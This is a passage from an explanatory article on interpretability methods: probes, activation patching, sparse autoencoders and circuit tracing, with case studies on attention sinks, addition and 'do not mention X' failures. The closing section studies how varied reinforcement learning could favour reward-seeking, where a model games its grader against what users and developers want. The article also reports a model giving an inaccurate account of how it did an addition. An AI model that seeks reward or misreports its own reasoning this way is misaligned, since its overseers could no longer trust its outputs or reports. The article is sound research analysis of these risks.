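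The two accounts are compatible. Training could create sinks because each head does better by contributing little, and the sinks could limit mixing as a result. To show that sinks form because they limit mixing, researchers would have to vary how much mixing needs to be limited while keeping the heads equally inactive.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If sinks form because heads have no other way to switch off, giving heads another way should make the sinks disappear. Qiu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding a gate that can scale a head's output down to almost nothing, depending on the current token. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent in a 15-billion-parameter model. The gated model also scored 58.8 on a long-input benchmark at 128,000 tokens,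 versus 31.7 without the gate.

Deployed models now use a more flexible form of Miller's idea. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, each head's softmax includes a learned sink logit that belongs to no token; *Heads of Security* (2026) gives the formula. Fixing this logit at zero produces Miller's extra one in the denominator.

These changes improve ordinary prediction only slightly. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), Miller's version lowered a 10-million-parameter model's loss of 4.21 by 0.016, and a learned sink lowered it by 0.019. At 350 million parameters, the learned sink's benefit was 0.010 with a standard error of 0.008, which could easily be chance. The surplus weight exists, but models seem to handle it almost as well by using the first token. The additive sink's small effect on document retrieval also showed that being able to switch off doesn't necessarily make a head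 better at finding the right text.

One finding about gates did not carry over from large models to small ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that gating failed to reproduce its published effect in models of about a million parameters. Changing the training objective while keeping the same architecture removed almost all of the sink. That fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which sinks depend on the task leaving heads with nothing useful to do.

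### Why models fail to keep repeating a word

Chatbots asked to repeat a single word many times sometimes drift into unrelated text. Yona and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the circuit that creates attention sinks.

The first token differs from most later ones because it can attend only to itself, so the first attention layer returns its value vector unmixed. At most later positions, the layer returns a blend of value vectors from different tokens. The next components detect the unmixed vector and enlarge it, which turns the first token into an attention sink.

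When one word repeats many times, however, attention averages mostly identical value vectors, so the result is close to that same vector whatever the weights. The repeated words therefore start to resemble a first token, and the model mistakenly turns them into attention sinks as well. Yona and colleagues corrected this failure with a targeted change to the circuit that did not harm the model's general performance.

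The central step in Yona and colleagues' explanation is as simple as any toy derivation. It works on a full-sized model partly because it concerns the first attention layer, where no earlier heads have changed the vectors. They also located the components that respond to the error and showed that changing them fixed it.

### Addition on circles

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three two-layer networks on modular addition, where sums wrap round at 53. Like the transformer Nanda analysed, all three learned to add using rotations: adding 1 rotates a circle by a fixed angle, and adding 53 returns it to the start. The networks used different angles. With further training and a continued penalty on large weights, the number of separate rotations grew towards the maximum of 26, although one would have been enough. If otherwise identical small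 networks differ in such details, a large model is unlikely to reproduce them exactly.

Large language models mostly do ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round, but *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters still represent numbers on circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and are combined with a straight line that tracks overall size. The paper calls this shape a helix. Intervening on the helix changed the models' answers, so the models use it.

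Nikankin and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and promote the answers that fit. They argue that models add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm.

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the answer is in the nineties. A parallel path uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach, rather than the method in its attribution graph.

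### Do the addition findings conflict?

These descriptions overlap more than their titles suggest. Take the sum 36 + 59. On a circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 and 59 are at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees and stands for a final digit of 5. On a circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, which stands for 95. If the model can read this second angle only to within 15 degrees, it can narrow the answer to between 91 and 99, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

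The parallel paths could therefore be using circles of different sizes. A neuron that responds to sums in the nineties could be using the larger circle, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be using the smaller one. On this view, the model represents numbers as a helix, and the heuristics are what individual neurons compute from it.

Researchers still disagree about how the neurons produce the sum. The small networks combine angles with trigonometric identities, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that large models do the same, but they did not establish how the MLPs turn two helices into a third. The neurons might closely approximate a general formula, or they might form a patchwork that works only for familiar numbers. The studies cover different models, so each answer could be right for some of them.

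### What the successful predictions had in common

In each case, the researchers found what the small network had learned. Their findings predicted something visible inside a large model, such as a head that attends to the token after a match or a value vector that shrinks, not just a fall in accuracy.

Each small task also shared a feature with ordinary text, and that feature rewards the same solution in both. Text repeats itself, as the 31.7 per cent of tokens in Şahin and colleagues' experiment shows. Many attention heads have nothing to contribute at most positions, and decimal digits wrap round at ten. If a small task lacks such a feature, its results may not transfer, however carefully someone has analysed the network.

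Exact rates are harder to carry over because they depend more on the set-up. The logarithmic growth of the sink's logit was the only prediction in the table that was not clearly confirmed in OLMo. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length. The proof uses a minimal task and a modified transformer, so this rate may not hold for a language model.

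A mechanism's importance is even harder to predict from a small model, because it depends on what else the network can do. In a two-layer model made only of attention heads, hardly anything besides an induction head could use a long context. A large model has many other components that could help it do so, and researchers can measure how much each one contributes only by removing or altering it in that model.

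## How can circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders mislead?

Evidence from inside a real model also depends on simplifying assumptions and can mislead when they are wrong. A probe can read information that the model never uses, and a patch can change an answer by a route that the model doesn't normally take. Tens of thousands of explanations can fit one tiny network. Sparse autoencoders score almost as well on standard tests when researchers keep parts of them random. Researchers can check for most of these problems, and they discovered several of the problems by trying the methods on toy models they already understood.

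### What a probe learns by itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that labelled words by part of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random choice from the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

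A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 per cent of the real labels right, but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and only 71.2 per cent on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer looks more informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

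However, a high control score isn't always caused by the probe, because a representation that identifies words clearly also makes random labels easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that got 74.48 per cent of random labels right. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels instead, which doesn't need the careful tuning that selectivity does.

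Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. Patching in states from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

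Even a probe that passes such controls may be reading information that the model ignores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It stores an input x in three hidden units as (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

which equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from the first unit, but that unit has no effect on the output.

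Ablation would reveal this, but it can also make information the network uses look unused. Removing the first unit changes nothing, even though the network uses x, because the third unit holds another copy. Single-direction ablation "is not a necessity test", in the words of the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026). Training a new probe after the ablation can show whether the information is still available.

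### A patch that opens a dormant route

The same network shows how patching can mislead. An input of 1 gives the hidden vector (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If a researcher runs the network on 1 but copies in the values of the first two units from the run on 5, the vector becomes (5, 0, 1). The output is still 1, so these two units seem not to contribute to it.

Subspace patching copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, for example, combines the first two units equally. The two vectors differ by 4/√2 along it, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 because the patch used the difference in the first unit to change the second unit, which is zero on every normal input. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction.

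Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this prediction to attention heads that pass on the position of the repeated name, and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's preference. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit gap between the two names. Values above 100 mean that the average preference reversed.

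| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| The trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

Replacing the activation along one direction in GPT-2's MLP had a large effect, even though replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the original preference. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't reach the rest of the network. That disconnected part distinguished the two name orders better than the connected part did, so a probe could read information in GPT-2 that the model can't use. After they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

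Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third unit can fail the same test even though it does carry x to the output. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5.

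That result depends on leaving the direction shortened. Rescaling it to length one brings the output back to 5, but the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the genuine direction's output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. They argue that the distinction is meaningful in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

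Wu and colleagues also question the experiments on real models. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual-stream direction. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that closes half the logit gap still matters. Wu and colleagues also say that Makelov and colleagues risked overfitting in a further experiment on factual recall, because they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

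Both groups agree that the residual stream carries the name's position and that this MLP contributes little. They disagree about whether activating a dormant route is an error or a discovery about the network. To explain a deployed model's failure, we need the route the model uses when it fails, so a dormant route is misleading.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with a patch of the whole state at the same place, as in the first row of the table. Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues validated in other ways, had a larger effect than the whole activation. Training a direction to change the output can therefore exaggerate the size of a real effect. A patch no larger than the natural difference between two runs can still activate a dormant route, so checking that the patch is a normal size is not enough.

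### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Researchers often confirm that they have found where a model stores a fact by editing that part of the model and changing the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the building's name reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back.

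The edits mainly used ROME, which changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer. ROME's developers had chosen layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing pointed to the early layers on average, though many individual facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If location mattered, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts traced there, but the correlation between tracing and editing success at that layer was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

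ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation in editing success to explain. But this is also a problem for the original reasoning, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP, and that the intervention stops working without the disconnected part of that direction. An edit could therefore create a new route to the new answer without changing the stored fact.

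Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where models hold information. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and trying to restore the correct answer, tracing results were related to editing success. But the choice of layer still predicted success far better than tracing did. The appropriate control is to try the same edit elsewhere in the model. The competing repairs of the 9.11 error, one to neurons and one to attention heads, also need this control, because either could correct the answer without affecting the cause of the mistake.

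### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Suppose an attention head normally adds 3 to the right answer's logit. When a researcher removes it, a later head that is usually inactive adds 2. The logit falls by only 1, a third of the first head's usual contribution.

According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found this kind of self-repair in large language models. GPT-2's circuit for the name task also includes backup heads that behave somewhat like the main ones. The early finding that models could lose many attention heads with little harm therefore doesn't show that those heads did nothing.

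A researcher can measure a head's direct contribution by removing it while holding later components at their original outputs. Ordinary ablation better tests what would happen if a developer deleted the head, because the deployed model could then compensate. A large effect under ordinary ablation is also evidence that the model depends on the component, although unfamiliar activations may cause part of the effect.

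### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR through different intermediate steps and give the same answers. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

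An exhaustive search of a network with two hidden layers of three units found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates, all consistent with the units' activations. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. It found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so even perfect causal scores didn't identify a single mechanism.

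When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger but also learns many more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would dominate. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were still tiny, so this is limited evidence about the effect of scale.

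Having more than one explanation for a model's behaviour is a bigger problem when two circuits agree on the tested inputs but predict different failures elsewhere. It arguably matters less if the explanations let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations with different underlying quantities make the same predictions. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the model it leaves out and to pass several kinds of test.

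### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that an explanation can fit a model's behaviour on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, using 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention head and compared each simplified model with the original.

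One simplified version of the model kept only the four most important dimensions of the head's queries and keys. It made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training, but often disagreed with it on new patterns, where the original was still almost always right. Someone who studied only those four dimensions would have predicted failures that the original model didn't have.

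Another simplification had the opposite fault. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so the simplification would have hidden some of the original's failures.

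Similar gaps also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java functions, and their simplified versions were less faithful on other programming languages. The gaps were smaller when many local clues supported the same prediction, so they may matter less for much ordinary text than for tasks that require an exact step. To catch these gaps, researchers have to test an explanation on inputs unlike the ones they used to build it.

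### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAE features are persuasive partly because their descriptions make sense. To score a feature automatically, researchers have a language model describe it from texts that activate it, then test whether the description identifies the tokens that activate it in other texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to versions with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

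The likely reason is that each token in a random network still has its own fixed vector. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a single word, which is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models usually responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. Training seems to produce more abstract features, but the standard score doesn't measure abstraction.

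Other results are more favourable to SAEs. In earlier work on one-layer transformers, the score did separate trained from random networks, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in untrained ones. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks, rather than abandoning SAEs. Research on probes had the same problem earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones, and argue that many criticisms of probes also apply to SAEs.

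Synthetic data allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They set each SAE to learn exactly 3,200 features. All four SAE designs reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones.

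The fourth design, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three found almost none. So the design of the SAE matters a lot. But Heap and colleagues had used TopK SAEs in their main experiments, so choosing a better design doesn't make the interpretability score reliable.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones on activations from real language models. In the partly random versions, they fixed some weights at their random starting values or let them move only a limited distance.

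| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute of the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that a good score on these tests can't establish that an SAE has found the features the model uses. The known-name features in Gemma have stronger support because researchers also intervened on them. Trained SAEs may still learn something useful. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a component of 0.6 in a new direction, enough to learn something.

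Korznikov and colleagues cite further studies in which SAEs generalised poorly or did badly in practical applications. If researchers know in advance which property they want to detect, the natural baseline is a plain probe trained on the same activations. When the probe does as well, the SAE adds little to detecting that property, though it may still reveal properties nobody had thought to look for.

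### Replacement networks and accidental connections

Circuit tracing relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder can produce the right output by a different method than the MLP uses. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy model of this with absolute values and repeated data. Suppose a layer turns (2, −3, 1) into (2, 3, 1) by taking the absolute value of each number separately. If this input recurs often in training, a transcoder could learn a single feature that activates on it and outputs the memorised answer. This uses one active feature instead of three, and transcoder training rewards using fewer active features.

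An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show a memorised answer where the real layer computes absolute values. A researcher could expose the difference by changing one of the three numbers, because the memorised answer has no separate part for each. The transcoder can diverge only so far from the real model, because it has to match the model's values after every layer. A transcoder that writes to several later layers may be able to diverge further, because it could replace a two-step route with direct ones. The intervention on the original model is therefore the strongest evidence for the Dallas prompt, rather than the graph.

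The connections between features can mislead even when the features are correct. A model with more features than dimensions must give them overlapping directions, which creates accidental connections between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly studied these connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), using networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the useful connections were strong in both, but the accidental connections in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

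In a more realistic version of the toy model, some accidental connections were as large as useful ones, so discarding the smallest weights would not separate the two. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary. The researchers could test each connection by removing it and measuring the loss, but a model with tens of millions of features has too many pairs of features to test each one. Anthropic designed attribution graphs partly to avoid this problem by tracing one prompt at a time.

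## How can a simple explanation be tested on a deployed model?

A toy derivation shows how a failure could happen. To show that a deployed model fails that way, researchers must measure the quantity the derivation depends on, then change that quantity and little else. For example, the instruction "do not mention X" often fails, and a popular explanation is that naming X makes the model more likely to produce it. But in the model studied most closely, the instruction usually made X less likely, and neither of two detailed studies separated the effect of naming X from the effect of forbidding it.

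### How something could happen and how it does

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly from how-actually explanations. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), Carl Craver illustrates the difference with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. The equations fitted the recorded currents closely, and some of their terms seemed to describe gates opening and closing in the cell's membrane. But nobody had found such gates, and Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the fit was no evidence for them. On Craver's account, researchers explained how the cell actually works only later, when they identified the channels that let ions through.

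In *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann argue that a toy model built within a well-confirmed theory can show how something actually happens, under certain conditions, while one that stands alone often shows only how it could happen. Real language models do compute softmax, but the formula takes the logits as given, and no confirmed theory predicts which logits training will produce. A softmax derivation therefore remains a how-possibly explanation until someone measures the logits.

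### From a possible explanation to a tested one

A test has five steps:

1. State the quantity the derivation depends on. For attention dilution, this is the logit gap on the heads that retrieve the fact.
2. Measure it in the model, both when the model fails and when it succeeds.
3. Derive a prediction that rival explanations don't share. Almost any theory of long inputs predicts falling accuracy, but few predict that the first tenth of the misleading passages will do most of the damage.
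4. Change that quantity alone and check whether the behaviour changes, with a control suited to the method, such as making the same edit elsewhere in the model.
5. Repeat the test on another model and a different set of prompts.

The fourth step is usually the hardest, because many interventions, such as lowering the attention temperature, change other things too.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes a way to describe the results of such interventions. Boman divides the process into stages, including the input text, its tokens, the internal computation, the choice of the next token and the generated text that the model reads back. For an intervention at stage j, let

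Δⱼ = error rate without the intervention − error rate with it

If Δⱼ is not zero, the system is sensitive to that intervention. For example, researchers can test whether a failure is "a tokenization error" by giving the model the same text in different tokens and comparing the error rates.

Boman warns that a positive Δⱼ doesn't make stage j the root cause. Suppose a developer blocks every spelling of a forbidden word when the system chooses its tokens. The model can no longer break the rule, so Δⱼ equals the whole original error rate. But the root cause was the high probability the model gave the word, not the token selection. Boman reports no experiments, so the value of the scheme depends on how well people choose the interventions.

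### "Do not mention X" with assumed logits

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and tells the model not to use the word "Paris". Treat all other answers as one competitor with a logit of 0, and let z be the logit of "Paris" without the instruction. Naming the word adds n to its logit, and forbidding it subtracts f. The probability of "Paris" is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z + n − f))

The table assumes that z is 2, n is 1 and f is 2.5.

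| Sentence added to the question | Names Paris? | Forbids Paris? | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use the word "table". | No | No | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| The word "Paris" has five letters. | Yes | No | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Do not name the city. | No | Yes | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Do not use the word "Paris". | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.62 |

With these numbers, naming the word raises the failure rate from 38 to 62 per cent. But the full instruction still lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.88 to 0.62, so a researcher who only compared prompts with and without the instruction would not notice the harm from naming the word. The same 0.62 would result if naming had no effect and f were only 1.5. To separate these explanations, researchers need the two middle rows, one where the sentence names the word without forbidding it and one where it forbids the word without naming it.

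Even the sign of n is uncertain. Copying heads could raise the logit of a word that the prompt mentions, but *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on copy suppression, in which a GPT-2 head lowers the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat.

### What the instruction does in one model

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "You use scissors to ___ paper". Rana measured the probability of that answer with and without an instruction not to use it, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction included.

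The model broke the rule 5 per cent of the time when the forbidden word had a baseline probability below 0.2, and 44 per cent when it was 0.8 or higher. This difference doesn't favour the naming explanation, because a likely word is harder to suppress whether or not naming it does harm. The results also don't fit a single value of n − f. A value of −1.3 matches the 21 per cent failure rate at baselines around 0.5, but predicts about 71 per cent at a baseline of 0.9. The instruction's effect must therefore vary with the baseline or from prompt to prompt.

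The paper's first version attributed 87.5 per cent of failures to "priming", because in those cases the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not". It didn't report how often the same pattern occurred when the model followed the instruction. In the revised version, the pattern appears in 89.6 per cent of failures and 92.6 per cent of successes, so it can't explain the failures. Rana also corrected several other errors, including patching runs that reused activations altered by earlier patches, and reran all the experiments.

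The revised paper counts priming only when the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability. This happened in 27.2 per cent of the 624 failures and 12.8 per cent of the 1,876 successes, or about 16 per cent of all prompts. The difference is partly due to the definition of failure, which requires the word to be probable after the instruction. But this measure misses any prompt where naming the word raised its probability and forbidding it lowered the probability by more, as in the last row of the toy table.

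### Evidence from the late layers

Rana also split the forbidden word's logit into contributions from each layer. For words with a baseline of at least 0.8, the last layer's MLP added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention heads subtracted 0.8 and 1.2. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups, so the difference comes from how the model responded to the instruction. But these figures cover only the forbidden word, whose probability depends on the difference between its logit and those of other answers, which the MLP may also have raised.

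Rana then replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the vector from a run without the instruction, on 250 prompts. This patch raised the forbidden word's probability where the model had followed the instruction, by 0.38 at the last layer, and lowered it where the model had failed to, by as much as 0.15 at layer 24.

The last-layer result adds little, because replacing the final vector reproduces the output without the instruction. The results a few layers earlier are more useful, since they show where the instruction's effect reaches the answer position. The drop in failures suggests that the instruction had raised the word's probability on average, but this was true of only 27.2 per cent of all failures. Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from five ranges of baseline probability, so words with a baseline of at least 0.8 made up about a fifth of the patched failures, compared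 with 70 per cent of all failures. Unlikely words, which usually have to become more probable before the model will choose them, were therefore overrepresented.

The patch also removes everything the instruction changed at that position, including the effects of both naming the word and forbidding it, so it provides causal evidence about the instruction as a whole but doesn't test the naming explanation. Rana recommends instructions that avoid the forbidden word, such as "do not mention any cities", but leaves for future work a comparison with instructions that name it. That comparison would test the naming explanation directly and would require only new prompts.

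### Rebound in nine models

Mann and colleagues tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, using 5,000 prompts. Each prompt contained a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that the forbidden word is most probable soon after the instruction. They call this ironic rebound, after the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear often think of one.

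Mann and colleagues' main measure compares the word's probability at each point with its probability after the longest stretches of text. A positive score means the word was more likely soon after the instruction than much later. Words often become less likely as their last mention gets further away, so the same pattern might appear if the prompt named the word without forbidding it. They also ran prompts without the instruction, but those didn't name the word either, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of naming it.

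Researchers disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 26.7 per cent of the heads raised the forbidden word's probability and 29.7 per cent lowered it. The strongest heads of both kinds were in the middle layers. If the heads that raise it are ordinary copying heads, disabling them should have a similar effect in a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. Testing this would show whether these heads account for n in the toy formula.

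The test also gave mixed results on other models, with GPT-OSS-20B showing little or even negative rebound. Several of the other models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, were never trained to follow instructions, so their failures may have a different cause from those of a deployed assistant. Naming is a plausible cause of some failures, but there is no good estimate yet of how many.

### When the weights are closed

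Users of commercial models usually can't patch activations or disable heads, but they can carry out the first three steps and part of the fourth. All four rows of the toy table are ordinary prompts. If a model gives the forbidden word in 62 of 100 answers when the instruction contains it and in 38 of 100 when it doesn't, the log-odds are 0.49 and −0.49. The difference, about 1, is an estimate of n that doesn't require access to logits. The estimate is most accurate at a temperature of 1, with no filter on unlikely tokens. It also depends on the two instructions forbidding the word equally strongly, so it is better to test several wordings of each.

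Rare failures take far more data to study. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent reliably, a researcher would need about 2,300 answers for each condition. Those answers should come from many prompts, because sampling one prompt repeatedly gives information only about that prompt. Providers also update their models, so alternating the conditions is safer than running one this week and the other next month.

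Boman also suggests intervening on the intermediate text. For letter counting, a researcher could give the model the word correctly spelled out letter by letter, then a slightly corrupted spelling, then irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text matters because filler alone improved some models' two-step answers in Greenblatt's tests. If the correct spelling helps the model and the corrupted one misleads it, the model is using the letters. Users of many commercial systems can't edit the model's private reasoning, so the researcher has to put the spelling in the prompt, where the model may treat it differently.

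Tests like these can refute an explanation. If instructions that name the word fail no more often than equally clear ones that don't, naming the word isn't the problem in that model. The tests can't show which component is responsible, which may not matter to a developer who only needs a better instruction but probably matters to someone who wants to predict failures on unfamiliar prompts. That person could find the mechanism in an open model, work out what behaviour it should produce, and look for that behaviour in the closed one.

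### Does varied training produce reward-seeking?

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers worry that it will produce reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that, even when its users or developers want something else. This failure could matter more than a forbidden word. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for how training pressures change a model's traits. Its derivation predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

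A toy version shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can earn the same reward in each environment through a skill specific to that environment or through reward-seeking, which starts out a thousand times rarer. Training adds a total of G to the logits of successful strategies, divided equally among K environments. A specific skill gains only from its own environment, while reward-seeking also keeps a fraction c of what it gains in each of the others. After training, the log of the ratio of reward-seeking to the specific skill is

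ln(1/1000) + cG(1 − 1/K)

If G is 8 and c is 1, the ratio rises from 0.001 with one environment to 1.3 with ten, which makes reward-seeking the more common strategy. If c is 0.5, the ratio with ten environments is only 0.04, so the conclusion depends on how well reward-seeking transfers. The formula also assumes that a rare strategy gains as quickly as a common one, that more variety doesn't change G, and that the specific skills don't transfer at all, although many real skills, such as arithmetic, do.

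The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research reports testing its framework in different RL pipelines and models.

### Measuring how a trait spreads

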